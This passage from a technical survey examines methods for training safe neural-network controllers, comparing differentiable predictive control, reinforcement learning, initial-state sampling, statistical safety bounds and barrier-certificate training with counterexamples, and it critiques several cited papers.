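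The comparison with reinforcement learning used a model of a building's temperatures. Each controller had to follow a daily temperature cycle and stay within limits, first in undisturbed conditions and then with random changes to the temperatures and the system's coefficients. DPC and the MPC variants had the correct undisturbed model, while the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO2, A2C and ACKTR had no model.

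| Controller | Mean violation, undisturbed | Mean violation, disturbed | Energy use, undisturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPC | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1,111 |
| Ordinary MPC | 0.000 | 1.106 | 897 |
| Robust MPC | 0.000 | 0.066 | 899 |
| Stochastic MPC | 0.000 | 0.572 | 897 |
| PPO2 | 2.525 | 3.546 | 531 |
| A2C | 1.608 | 1.883 | 732 |
| ACKTR | 0.557 | 0.768 | 1,496 |

DPC was the only controller with no violations under disturbance, but it used about 24% more energy than ordinary MPC. The same objective weights evidently produced a different tradeoff between safety and energy in the two controllers. The reinforcement-learning algorithms had the same number of gradient updates as DPC, and Drgoňa and colleagues acknowledge that more training might have improved their results. The experiment therefore shows that knowing the model greatly reduces the data needed, but it provides little evidence of how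 well reinforcement learning could eventually do.

Later work extends this training method. Mukherjee, Drgoňa and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Differentiable Predictive Control*, allow nonlinear models and train a second network, V, alongside the controller. V is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that should fall at every step as the system settles. Another ReLU penalty, on V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)), applies whenever V rises, and its gradient reaches the controller through the same rollout. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) also backpropagates through a known model, and its controller takes all past states as input. The safety guarantee in Wu and Drgoňa (2026) applies to controllers trained by DPC.

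### When the model is wrong

Backpropagation gives the gradient for the model, which may differ from the gradient for the real system. Suppose the cart's track slopes slightly, adding 0.02 to the cart's movement at every step, and the model omits the slope. Training ends with a set point of 0.8 and a penalty of zero, but the real cart settles at 0.84. The model's derivative is still correct, because a constant push does not depend on θ. Training could combine the model's derivatives with violations measured on the real cart, and would then find the safe set point, 0.76. If the model had the effect of the control input wrong, the derivative would be distorted too, and an error in the sign of that effect would reverse it.

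Training tends to make model errors more harmful, since gradient descent can end up at parameter settings that have a low loss only because the model is wrong about them.

Drgoňa and colleagues also tested an adaptive version of DPC that learns the model from data. It adds the model's prediction error to the loss, trains the model and the controller together, and keeps updating both during use. On the building, its mean violation was 0.000 without disturbances and 0.053 with both kinds of disturbance. DPC with the correct model had zero violation in both cases. The 0.053 is slightly better than the 0.066 for robust MPC, which had the correct model.

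When the controller and the model are trained on one loss, the penalty's gradient also reaches the model's coefficients. The penalty can then fall because the model predicts safer trajectories, even if the controller has not improved. Only the prediction-error term opposes this. Updating the model on prediction error alone would remove the problem.

### Abrupt changes in the dynamics

Even a perfect model can give a useless gradient if the dynamics switch abruptly, as when a foot hits the ground. Suppose a cart that reaches 0.75 drops off a ledge, lands at 1 and stays there. A long rollout ends at 1 for any set point above 0.75, so the violation is always 0.2 and its derivative with respect to the set point is zero. If the set point is 0.75 or less, the cart is safe and a hinge penalty is zero. Since the penalty has no gradient on either side of 0.75, the performance cost moves the set point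 past the ledge to 1.

Although the penalty is graded, the jump has the same effect here as the yes/no verdict had in the loss. Replacing the ledge with a steep ramp would restore a derivative, but a very large one that exists only over a narrow range of positions.

### Averaging over learned models

In *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Liu, Nishioka and Belta (2021) train a controller for a system with unknown dynamics. They train it on many slightly different models to counter model bias, which they say comes from placing full confidence in an inaccurate model.

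Two networks learn the dynamics, one for the system's motion without control and one for the effect of the control input. Each randomly switches off 5% of the units in its dropout layers, so each choice of units gives a slightly different model. For each update of the controller, Liu and colleagues sample 200 starting states and a separate model for each. They raise the average robustness of the 200 rollouts by backpropagating through the sampled models. A controller that works only because of one model's errors gets a low average.

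Training alternates between the model and the controller. The first data come from random control inputs. Each improved controller then runs on the real system, and the new data improve the model in the regions the task requires. During these runs, a safety filter based on control barrier functions adjusts the inputs, and an emergency stop ends any run in which the filter fails.

The main test was a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to pick up and place an object within six seconds while avoiding an obstacle. Liu and colleagues tested the controller from 100 random starting states after each training cycle. With the filter, its success rate over the five cycles was 0%, 2%, 14%, 83% and 100%. It also reached 100% without the filter. After the first cycle, the controller violated the safety constraints in 24% of tests without the filter and 10% with it, so the filter helped most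 while the model was poor.

The arm needed 180 runs in total. Liu and colleagues compare this with the 2,000 runs an earlier reinforcement-learning method needed on an easier task, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. They also trained three real wheeled robots with about 13 minutes of driving, and all 20 test runs succeeded. With only 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

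Liu and colleagues did not train a controller on a single fixed model for comparison, so their results do not show how much the averaging contributed. The sampled models also share training data, so they may all be wrong in the same way in a region the robot never visited.

Dropout can also help when applied to the controller instead of the model. *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application* (2021) tested this by training controllers to swing up a pole attached to a cart, using gradients through a learned model. With dropout in the controller, 98% of experiments succeeded by the fourth trial and all of them by the fifth. Without it, some had still not succeeded by the last trial. The paper suggests that the randomness helps training escape local minima.

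### Training without the model's derivatives

Policy-gradient methods, the basis of many reinforcement-learning algorithms, estimate the gradient from the losses of randomly varied rollouts. The controller adds noise to the inputs it chooses, and training makes the inputs that preceded low losses more likely. This requires the loss of each rollout and how likely the controller was to choose each input, but no model, so the controller can be trained on the real system. The method also works with the ledge, because with noisy inputs, higher set points lead to more falls, and the estimate reflects this.

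The disadvantage of the policy gradient is that its estimate is noisy. Suppose the cart's set point is 0.9, the loss is a hinge penalty with λ = 1 on the position after 100 steps, and each input has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Backpropagation gives the correct slope, 1, from a single rollout. The basic policy-gradient estimate also averages 1, but its standard deviation is about 50, so reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 250,000 rollouts. A standard improvement is to subtract a baseline, here the average penalty of 0.1, from each loss. This reduces the standard deviation to about 6 and the number of rollouts to about 3,400.

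Reusing old rollouts saves data but can add noise. An updated controller would have chosen the old inputs with different probabilities, so training has to reweight the old samples, which is called importance sampling. *Dropout Strategy in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a bound on the resulting variance and limits the variance by discarding some samples. It compares this method with PPO, a widely used algorithm, on Atari games, and acknowledges that the discarded samples may include ones that would have improved the controller considerably.

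Gradient-free search, such as the particle swarm of Deshmukh and colleagues, can handle abrupt switches and a maximum over starting states, but it scales poorly to large networks. Estimating a gradient by changing one parameter at a time, for example, takes one extra evaluation of the loss per parameter. This is practical for their 41-parameter network, but a network with three layers of 256 units has more than 131,000 weights. Backpropagation computes the gradient for all of them in one backward pass.

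| Method | What it needs | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through a known model | Derivatives of the model, controller and penalty | Differences between the model and the system, and abrupt switches |
| Backpropagation through a learned model | Recorded data from the system | Errors where data are scarce |
| Policy gradient | Loss values and the probabilities of the chosen inputs | Random noise, which grows with the horizon |
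| Gradient-free search | Loss values | Incomplete search when there are many parameters |

A policy gradient or a gradient-free search avoids the bias of a wrong model only when it runs on the real system. In simulation, the loss values come from the simulator, so its errors still bias training. Using the model's derivatives does not always shorten training. For example, *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* reports a training time similar to that of reinforcement learning.

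## Choosing the initial states

A rollout's gradient corrects the controller only along that rollout's trajectory, so what the controller learns depends on where the rollouts start. Training can simulate trajectories from only some of the states in the initial set X₀, so someone has to choose which states to use and how to weight them.

### Lists, grids, random samples and searches

The simplest choice is a fixed list of initial states. *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (Meng and Fan) draws a finite number of states uniformly from X₀ and trains on them. If the controller fails in a region covering 0.1% of X₀, a list of 1,000 random states has a 37% chance of missing that region, and further training on the list will not correct the failure. The network can also learn to be safe from the listed states but not from states between them.

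A grid spaces the starts evenly, so it leaves no large gaps. It can also support a guarantee if the margins of any two trajectories differ by at most K times the distance between their starts. If every state in X₀ is within a distance r of a grid point, and the margin at every grid point is above K·r, then every start in X₀ is safe over the simulated horizon. For the cart's four-step rollout, K is 1/16. Five grid points at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 put every start within 0.05 of a grid point, so a margin above 0.05/16, or about 0.003, at each is enough. Wu and Drgoňa's guarantee relies on a similar assumption.

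The drawback of a grid is that, with 10 values per state variable, a system with n variables needs 10ⁿ rollouts to evaluate the loss once.

| System | State variables | Grid points | Time at a million rollouts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 10¹² | 12 days |
| F-16 fighter jet | 17 | 10¹⁷ | 3,200 years |

So and Fan (2023) use the jet as a test system in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They note that the classical method for computing which states a controller can keep safe also uses a grid, and in practice handles at most five continuous state variables.

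*Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* draws a new random set of starts at every gradient step. The sampling error of the average loss depends on the number of samples and the spread of the losses, not directly on the number of state variables, so this method remains practical for the quadcopter and the jet. Over 10,000 steps with 100 starts each, training would include about 1,000 starts from the 0.1% region, but only about one batch in ten would contain any of them. In the other batches, the loss would not penalize a change that improves performance but makes that region more dangerous.

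An adversarial search looks for the failures directly. Leung and Pavone (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, train a recurrent controller, search for starts from which it violates the formula, and retrain it on those starts together with fresh random samples. The fresh samples keep the controller from getting worse elsewhere. They consider three search methods:

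- Projected gradient descent moves the start in the direction that lowers the robustness, and puts it back into X₀ if it leaves. Backpropagation supplies this gradient too, since a rollout is differentiable in its first state.
- The cross-entropy method samples many starts, keeps the worst ones and samples again near them.
- Simulated annealing makes random moves and sometimes accepts one that leads to a safer start, so that the search can leave a local minimum.

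If a search finds no initial state that leads to a violation, one may still exist, whereas a formal verifier that completes its check can rule this out. Leung and Pavone acknowledge that adversarial training generally improves a controller but guarantees nothing about it. They therefore add a second stage at run time. If this stage predicts a violation, it takes further gradient steps on the controller.

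### Average loss and worst-case loss

Suppose the trajectory from one initial state in 100 exceeds the limit by 0.2 and the rest are safe. The average violation is 0.002 and the maximum is 0.2. A controller that exceeds the limit by a harmless 0.002 from every initial state has the same average.

Averaging also weakens the effect of the penalty weight, as it did for the fixed list of N starts. For example, the cart's limit at 0.8 could be a gate that is closed in only 1% of starts. The controller can't react to the gate because its only parameter is its set point θ. Every start contributes to the performance cost, which still falls at a rate of 0.4 per unit of θ at the limit, but only 1% of starts contribute to the penalty. The hinge weight therefore has to rise from 0.4 to 40. If it stays at 0.4, training ends with θ = 0.998, and the cart goes almost 0.2 past the gate whenever the gate is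 closed.

A weight of 40 is right on average but makes training uneven. With batches of ten starts and a step size of 0.1, about 90% of batches contain no closed gate, and each moves the set point up by 0.04 near the limit. A batch with one closed gate moves it down by 0.36. Sampling the rare closed-gate starts more often makes training smoother. If half the starts in each batch have a closed gate, a weight of 0.8 is enough.

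The dilution is this strong because all the starts share one parameter. If the network could observe the gate and treat the two cases separately, the original weight of 0.4 would be enough, because averaging would divide the rare starts' performance term by 100 as well as their penalty. But their whole gradient would be 100 times smaller, so the network would learn slowly from them.

Learning is also slower from harder initial states, even when all initial states are equally common. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a toy problem made of separate chains, each with its own policy. At every link, one action ends the episode in failure and the other lets it continue. The policy gradient is noisiest for the longest chain, so its policy converges last if every chain gets the same number of samples.

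Taking the maximum over starts removes the dilution, but the gradient then comes from a single start. Suppose a robot in a corridor passes too close to the left wall from one start and too close to the right wall from another. The gradient moves the controller away from the wall with the larger violation, then reverses when the violation at the other wall becomes larger. Random batches also add noise. In the gate example, a batch of 100 has a maximum violation of 0.2 if it includes a closed gate, which happens 63% of the time, and zero otherwise.

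One compromise is to average over only the tail of worst starts, for example the worst 5%. If one start in 100 violates by 0.2, the tail average is 0.04 and the gate example needs a weight of 2. Several starts contribute to each gradient, so it is steadier than the gradient of the maximum. Failures much rarer than the chosen tail are still diluted, so the same violation in one start in 1,000 would need a weight of 20.

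### Starts from which no controller is safe

A car travels at 10 m/s, is 10 m from a wall, and can brake at most at 4 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the wall whatever the controller does. In a simulation that lets the car pass through the wall, the smallest possible violation is 2.5 m.

*FAITH* (2026) defines the optimal safety value of a state as the lowest peak violation that any policy can achieve from it, and defines a state as feasible if some policy can keep the system out of the unsafe set forever. For the car, a state is feasible if the distance from the wall is at least v²/8.

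A doomed start can determine a worst-case loss by itself. Suppose the training set also contains a car at 10 m/s that is 30 m from the wall. One controller stops this car in time, and another brakes too late and overshoots by 2 m. If both brake fully from the doomed start, both have a maximum violation of 2.5 m. The gradient comes only from the doomed start, where the brakes are already at their limit, so training doesn't correct the late braking. The average violation distinguishes the two controllers, at 1.25 m and 2.25 m, but it can't reach zero either, so a multiplier on it would keep growing.

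So and colleagues make the same point about a yes/no score. If the set contains even one infeasible start, every policy has the same worst-case value and so ranks equally by that measure. Their example is a driving task in which an adversary picks the worst conditions. The adversary could always pick a snowstorm and a speed at which the car is certain to lose its grip, and the policy would never learn to drive in good weather.

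For the car, a formula identifies the infeasible initial states, from which no controller can stay safe, and one can delete them before training. With up to about five state variables, a grid computation can identify them. For larger systems, feasibility-guided exploration (FGE), a method by So and colleagues, learns which initial states are feasible while training the controller. FGE can also vary conditions other than the initial state, such as road friction.

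In a system without randomness, one safe rollout proves that a start is feasible, but a crash may only mean that the current controller is poor. So and colleagues therefore train a classifier on a mixture of two kinds of data: starts from which some earlier controller was safe, always labelled feasible, and recent rollouts, labelled by their outcome. An infeasible start never gets a "feasible" label, so a perfectly fitted classifier gives it a score of 0. If 90% of the mixture consists of known safe starts, one that makes up the same share of both kinds of data scores at least 0.9, even if the current controller always crashes from there. A threshold between 0 and 0.9 separates this start from the infeasible ones. A real network can still misclassify starts it has never seen.

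Training then draws its starts from three distributions:

1. The base distribution is the ordinary one over the whole set.
2. The exploration distribution contains starts that the classifier currently marks as infeasible. Without it, a weak controller would prove few starts feasible and would then train on little else.
3. The rehearsal distribution contains starts that the classifier marks as feasible but on which a second network expects the current controller to do badly. FGE stores these and trains on the whole collection, which is steadier than chasing the latest worst case.

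So and colleagues report that FGE made over 50% more of the challenging starts safe than the best existing method. In a task where a hopping robot can fall into a gap between two platforms, a third of the exploration samples were at the gap once the controller had solved everything else. The controller eventually learned to recover there, while a competing method that also adapts its starts did not. In a driving task, removing the exploration distribution sharply reduced the number of hard starts that FGE solved. Removing the rehearsal distribution reduced that number less, but it reduced the number of easy starts solved more and made training unstable.

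These experiments had no performance objective and used the yes/no score with reinforcement learning, so they do not show how the scheme would interact with a graded penalty and its weight. The safety rates also treat a start as feasible only if at least one of the tested methods made it safe, so a start where every method failed would not lower any method's rate.

FGE keeps doomed starts out of the rehearsal distribution, where they would do the most damage, but still samples them through the exploration distribution. Deleting them from X₀ takes less work, but the safety claim then covers fewer initial states. The car's controller, for example, would be safe only if something else kept the car from ever being 10 m from a wall at 10 m/s.

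### One controller for starts that need different routes

Even if every initial state is feasible, a single network may not handle them all well. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Serizawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, illustrates this with a vehicle that has to get round an obstacle. The best route passes to the right of the obstacle when the initial heading is 0° or 30°, but to the left when it is 60°, so it switches sides at some heading between 30° and 60°. An ordinary network's output changes gradually with its input, so near that heading the network may steer the vehicle between the two routes, towards the obstacle.

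Their remedy is to group the starts by route and train a separate controller for each group:

1. Sample starts and obstacle positions, and compute the best trajectory for each with an ordinary optimiser.
2. Describe each trajectory by its distances from all the others, and cluster these descriptions. The clustering algorithm chooses the number of groups itself and settled on four.
3. Train a classification network to predict the group from the initial state and the obstacles.
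4. Train one recurrent controller per group to raise the average robustness and lower the control effort.

In the main test, the vehicle had 25 steps to reach a goal. On the way it had to pass through at least one of two transit regions and avoid two randomly placed obstacles. The single controller and the four specialised ones trained on the same total number of cases, 48,000, and were tested on 200 new ones.

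| Measure | Single controller | Four controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that satisfied the formula | 0.800 | 0.915 |
| Mean robustness | 0.304 | 0.457 |
| Mean control cost, where both succeeded | 54.09 | 49.55 |
| Controller training time | 12,394 s | 11,775 s |

The single controller sent the vehicle through the same transit region from every start. From some starts this was a long detour, and the vehicle ran out of time. The specialised controllers used both regions. Clustering failed less often, but it did not leave wider margins when both approaches succeeded. In the four successful examples for which the study gives separate figures, the single controller had the higher robustness.

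The difference of 23 cases in 200 is too large to be chance, but clustering may not explain all of it. Four networks have more parameters than one of the same size. In the study's equations, the controllers receive only the vehicle's past states as input, while the classification network receives the obstacle positions. If the implementation matches the equations, the single controller had to avoid obstacles without any input about where they were. A fairer comparison would use a larger single network that also receives the obstacle positions. The training times also leave out the optimiser's work and the classification network.

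### Estimating the share of safe starts

Drgoňa and colleagues turn their count of safe rollouts from sampled starts into a guarantee. Let μ be the true probability that a rollout from a random start is safe, and let μ̂ be the share of safe rollouts among m independent starts. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·e^(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

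ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

Therefore, μ is at least μ̂ − ε with confidence of at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 starts and 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and ε is √(5.298/20,000), or about 0.016. If all 10,000 rollouts are safe, then with 99% confidence the controller is safe from at least 98.4% of starts, weighted by their probability of being sampled.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number of failures, but its bound is looser than necessary when there are none. A controller with a safety probability of μ passes all m tests with probability μ^m. For m = 10,000, this is below 1% unless μ is at least 0.9995, so passing all 10,000 tests supports a claim of 99.95% safety. Showing that 99.9% of starts are safe takes about 4,600 rollouts without a failure by this argument, and 2.6 million by Hoeffding's inequality.

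Drgoňa and colleagues also account for the finite horizon by counting a rollout as stable only if it ends in a terminal set. They assume that the trained controller can keep the system in that set without violating a constraint. Under that assumption, a rollout that passes remains safe at all later times. They also assume that the model matches the real system exactly.

The validation procedure draws m starts, trains the controller on them, simulates it from each one and computes the bound. If the bound is too low, it increases m and repeats. As written, this tests the controller on the same starts used to train it, but Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the controller does not depend on the test starts. A network that had memorised 10,000 starts could be safe when started from any of them and unsafe from every other state, and the procedure would still certify it at 98.4%.

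Drawing new starts after training solves this problem with little extra work. Making the bound hold for every possible network at once would instead require dividing δ by the number of networks. With 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each, ε would be 3.3, and a bound on a probability is useless once ε reaches 1. Repeated attempts also need a correction, because each one is another chance to pass by luck. For up to ten attempts, dividing δ by ten is enough and lowers the bound only from 98.4% to about 98.1%.

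The second problem is that μ̂ can overestimate the probability in the theorem, which is the probability that a rollout is stable and also satisfies the constraints. Each rollout gets a score of 0 or 1 for stability and another for satisfying the constraints, and μ̂ is the mean of the two scores over all rollouts. Suppose that every rollout satisfies the constraints but 20% fail to reach the terminal set. The mean is 0.9 and, with 10,000 initial states, the procedure would give a lower bound of 88.4% on the share of rollouts that pass both tests, although the true share is about 80%. The mean can never be lower than the share that passes both, so any error from this averaging makes the controller look safer than it is. The two figures agree if every rollout passes both tests.

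### The stochastic extension

*Learning Stochastic Parametric Differentiable Predictive Control Policies* (Drgoňa, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) adds a random disturbance at every step, so each initial state can lead to many trajectories. The paper simulates several disturbance sequences from each initial state. A trajectory scores 1 only if it satisfies every constraint and ends in the terminal set, which removes the problem with the mean.

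The paper's first example uses 3,333 sampled initial states with ten disturbance sequences each, and treats the 33,330 rollouts as independent. Rollouts from the same initial state are not independent, because a bad initial state tends to worsen all ten. A safe way to count them is to average the results of the ten rollouts from each state and treat each average as one sample, which leaves 3,333 samples.

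They report that the controller satisfies the requirements with a probability of at least 0.9951, at 99% confidence. But they set δ to 0.99, and the confidence in their formula is 1 − δ, which is 1%. With δ = 0.01, the formula can't give more than 0.991, even if all 33,330 rollouts pass. Their figure implies that about 99.8% of the rollouts passed. The bound at 99% confidence is then about 0.989 if the rollouts count as independent, and 0.970 if only the initial states do. Both bounds would still have to be computed on new data, because the example appears to reuse the training set.

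The controller may still be good. Its pass rate of 99.8% is high, and a correct test on new initial states might well confirm it.

### Rare starts and a shifted distribution

A bound of 98.4% allows up to 1.6% of starts to be unsafe. These could be scattered or form one corner of X₀ from which the controller always crashes. A machine that makes 1,000 runs a day from such a distribution could average 16 crashes a day without contradicting the bound. The count also ignores severity: a rollout that barely exceeds the limit and one that ends in a high-speed collision both score 0. Ruling out an unsafe corner requires a method that covers every start, such as computing reachable sets.

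The percentage also depends on the distribution from which the test starts are drawn. If test starts are drawn uniformly from X₀ but 20% of real runs begin in an unsafe corner that makes up 1.6% of it, the failure rate in use is at least 20%. If no start is more than ten times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure rate can be at most ten times as high, so the bound of 1.6% becomes 16%.

The distribution of initial states can easily shift by accident between testing and use. A delivery robot tested from random positions may start most of its actual trips from one crowded loading bay. Testing from recorded starts would fix that, but the recordings come from the old controller, and a new controller may bring the robot to different places.

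## Penalising violations of a barrier condition, and retraining on counterexamples

Unlike any number of rollouts, a barrier certificate can prove safety for every trajectory from the initial set, for all time. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. At every state where B(x) = 0, the motion of the closed loop makes B fall.

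The states where B ≤ 0 form a region that contains the initial set and excludes the unsafe set. Condition 3 requires the rate of change of B, Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x)·ẋ, to be negative on the boundary of this region. Here ∇B is the gradient of B with respect to the state, and ẋ is the velocity of the state under the controller.

The proof in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) works by contradiction. Suppose a trajectory starts where B ≤ 0 and later reaches an unsafe state, where B > 0. B changes continuously along the trajectory, so there is a last moment before the unsafe state at which B = 0. B is positive between that moment and the unsafe state, so it can't have been falling at that moment, which contradicts condition 3.

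This argument holds however long a trajectory runs. To escape, whether after a second or a year, a trajectory must cross the boundary, and condition 3 rules that out. The condition must hold at every boundary state, because if it fails at even one, every trajectory might escape there.

A system that moves in discrete steps can jump over the boundary without landing on it. For such a system, condition 3 must require B to be at most 0 at the next state whenever B(x) ≤ 0. For the cart, take B(x) = x − 0.8. Where B(x) ≤ 0, the next position, 0.5x + 0.5θ, is largest when x = 0.8, which gives a next value of B of 0.5(θ − 0.8). With θ = 0.81 this is 0.005, so checking one step from x = 0.8 reveals the fault that the four-step rollout missed.

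### Control barrier functions

A barrier certificate applies to a system whose controller is fixed. A control barrier function B must meet conditions 1 and 2, and at every boundary state some available input must make B fall. It shows that safe inputs exist, but someone still has to find a controller that chooses them.

Deshmukh and colleagues consider systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u, for which Ḃ = ∇B·f + (∇B·G)u. A strong enough input makes Ḃ negative wherever ∇B·G is not zero. Where it is zero, the input does not affect Ḃ, so ∇B·f must itself be negative. Their unit-circle example fails this test at (0, 1), where Ḃ is 2 for every input. If the inputs are limited, one has to check whether the best permitted input makes Ḃ negative at each boundary state.

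The paper's formal definition is too strict because it imposes the test at all states, when the test makes sense only on the boundary. At the lowest point of a smooth B inside the region, the gradient is zero, so Ḃ is zero for every input.

### Training against a fixed barrier

Deshmukh and colleagues choose a control barrier function first and then train a network to respect it. For the car and the bicycle in their tests, B is a quadratic function, so its region is an ellipse or an ellipsoid. The procedure is:

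1. Start with random network weights and a list of initial states.
2. For each state on the list, simulate the closed loop and add a barrier penalty to the performance cost.
3. Search for the weights that minimise the largest total on the list.
4. Ask dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, whether any state has B(x) = 0 and Ḃ(x) > −0.0001.
5. If dReal proves that no such state exists, accept the controller. Otherwise dReal returns a small box that may contain one. Add the centre of the box to the list and go back to step 2.

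The first of their two penalties, the maximal penalty, is

(1 + max(0, Ḃ(x)))^(2l) − 1,

where l is a positive integer. With Ḃ = 0.5 and l = 2, it is 1.5⁴ − 1, or about 4.06. Its slope at the limit is 2l, whereas a squared hinge has a slope of zero there. With l = 1 the penalty is 2Ḃ + Ḃ² on the unsafe side, a hinge plus a squared hinge. It can therefore be exact at a finite weight, as a hinge can, and raising l has much the same effect as raising the weight.

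The solver can reject a controller whose penalty is zero. Suppose the cart moves continuously, with ẋ = θ − x, and the list contains only the boundary state x = 0.8. At that state, Ḃ = θ − 0.8, and the penalty's slope of at least 2 outweighs the performance cost's slope of 0.4. Training ends at θ = 0.8 with a penalty of zero. But Ḃ is then 0, so dReal rejects the controller and returns x = 0.8, which is already on the list. Penalising max(0, Ḃ + 0.001) instead would leave enough margin for the proof.

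The list also contains the original initial states, so the maximal penalty applies to them too, although they lie inside the region, where B can safely rise. For a cart that starts at 0, Ḃ = θ, so any movement towards the goal is penalised. At the safe setting θ = 0.8 with l = 2, the penalty is 1.8⁴ − 1, or about 9.5. Training would settle at θ = 0, and the cart would never move. This conflict doesn't arise for the car and the bicycle because their goals lie at the centre of the region, where B is lowest, so a falling B usually means progress.

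### The exponential penalty and its sign

The second penalty replaces the rate of change with a finite difference. If x′ is the state a short time Δ after x, the penalty is

e^(B(x′) + (Δ − 1)·B(x)).

It needs only the values of B at two simulated states. Deshmukh and colleagues say that they obtained it by rearranging the inequality

(B(x′) − B(x))/Δ < B(x).

Rearranging the inequality gives B(x′) − (1 + Δ)B(x) < 0, but the exponent is B(x′) − (1 − Δ)B(x), which has the opposite sign on Δ. The two expressions agree only where B(x) = 0.

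The exponent appears to be the correct version. If B(x) = −1 and Δ = 0.1, the inequality requires B(x′) to be below −1.1, so a state already well inside the region would have to move further in, which is impossible if −1 is the lowest value of B. With the same values, the exponent is negative whenever B(x′) is below −0.9, which lets the state approach the boundary at a limited rate. The right-hand side of the inequality should therefore be −B(x). *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) uses a condition of the same form as the exponent: B(x′) ≤ (1 − α)B(x), with α between 0 and 1.

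On the boundary, the exponential penalty is much weaker than the maximal one. Its slope with respect to Ḃ is only about Δ. With Δ = 0.1, the penalty is about 1.05 when Ḃ = 0.5 and 0.95 when Ḃ = −0.5, compared with 4.06 and 0 for the maximal penalty with l = 2. The exponential formula has no coefficient to strengthen the penalty, although Deshmukh and colleagues want to penalise violations very heavily.

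### Results with a fixed barrier

The three test systems were a Dubins' car that has to follow a path at constant speed, an academic model with three state variables, and a bicycle that has to stay upright. "Tansig" is an activation function equivalent to the hyperbolic tangent. Each round is one pass through training and verification.

| System | Activation | Parameters | Penalty | Rounds | Solver time | Optimiser time |
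|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins' car | tansig | 41 | exponential | 2 | 7.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Dubins' car | tansig | 51 | exponential | 2 | 8.7 s | 4.2 s |
| Dubins' car | tansig | 81 | exponential | 4 | 13.4 s | 8.9 s |
| Dubins' car | ReLU | 41 | maximal | 2 | 7.6 s | 3.1 s |
| Academic model | ReLU | 51 | maximal | 37 | 307 s | 1,152 s |
| Academic model | tansig | 56 | maximal | 47 | 192 s | 1,553 s |
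| Bicycle | tansig | 161 | maximal | 35 | 699 s | 175 s |

These results do not show which penalty is better. The two car controllers with 41 parameters are the closest comparison, and both needed two rounds, but they differ in activation as well as penalty. The optimiser was a particle swarm, so the results also give little evidence of how either penalty behaves under gradient descent.

Deshmukh and colleagues' statement that the solver dominates the running time is true for the car and the bicycle, but not for the academic model, where the optimiser took about four to eight times as long as the solver. The solver stopped the method at four state variables, on the pole balanced on a cart, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables.

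### Whether counterexamples make training monotonic

Deshmukh and colleagues argue that adding counterexamples makes training monotonic, so that the controller does not become less safe from one round to the next. They reason that the loss takes the maximum over the list, so it can be low only if the penalty is low at every earlier counterexample.

Adding states to the list can't lower the best achievable loss, but each new controller isn't necessarily safer than the last. Suppose a point moves along a line with velocity b − kx and has to stay between −1 and 1, with B(x) = x² − 1. A first controller with b = 0.5 and k = 0 drifts to the right and fails at x = 1, where Ḃ = 1. Retraining on that state could give b = −0.5 and k = 0, which drifts to the left and fails at x = −1, where Ḃ is also 1. Training has to find a controller with k greater than |b|, which is safe, only when both states are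 on the list.

This boundary has two points, so the process soon ends. With two or more state variables, the boundary usually has infinitely many points, and each correction can cause a failure somewhere else. A particle swarm may also miss the best weights and return a controller that is worse at the old counterexamples.

The performance cost can also hide a violation. If one state has a performance cost of 10 and no penalty, and another has a cost of 1 and a penalty of 4.06, the maximum over the two states is 10 whether or not training removes the violation. Deshmukh and colleagues choose l so that the penalty exceeds the performance cost, but for any fixed l the penalty approaches zero as the violation does, so the performance cost can still hide small violations.

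Some rounds may add no useful information. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, point out that solvers such as dReal can return spurious counterexamples, which are states where the condition actually holds. Mulagaleti and Del Prete cite a counterexample method that is guaranteed to finish, but it requires a convex barrier function and a global optimisation in every round.

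### Finding more counterexamples per round

Isolated counterexamples are one reason the cycle repeats so often. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when a gradient search looks for violations before an exact verifier runs. The search explores only the neighbourhood of its current point, so it can find no violations even when another part of the state space contains many. The computationally intensive verifier then runs too early and finds one of the missed states, which starts another round of training.

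Clement and colleagues instead map the regions where violations occur. They sample states, label each one by whether it violates a condition, and train an ensemble of randomised decision trees to divide the state space into safe and violating boxes. They then draw many counterexamples from the violating boxes, check each one exactly, and use them for training. The map can miss violations, so a formal verifier is still needed for the final check. They report shorter certification times on every benchmark. However, they train only the certificate and keep the controller fixed, so fixing a violation may mean shrinking the certified region rather than making the controller safer.

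*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines counterexamples from gradient search, a particle swarm and a generative network, and adds those that a solver finds during verification. Its certificate is a Lyapunov function rather than a barrier, but the training cycle is the same.

### Learning the barrier and the controller together

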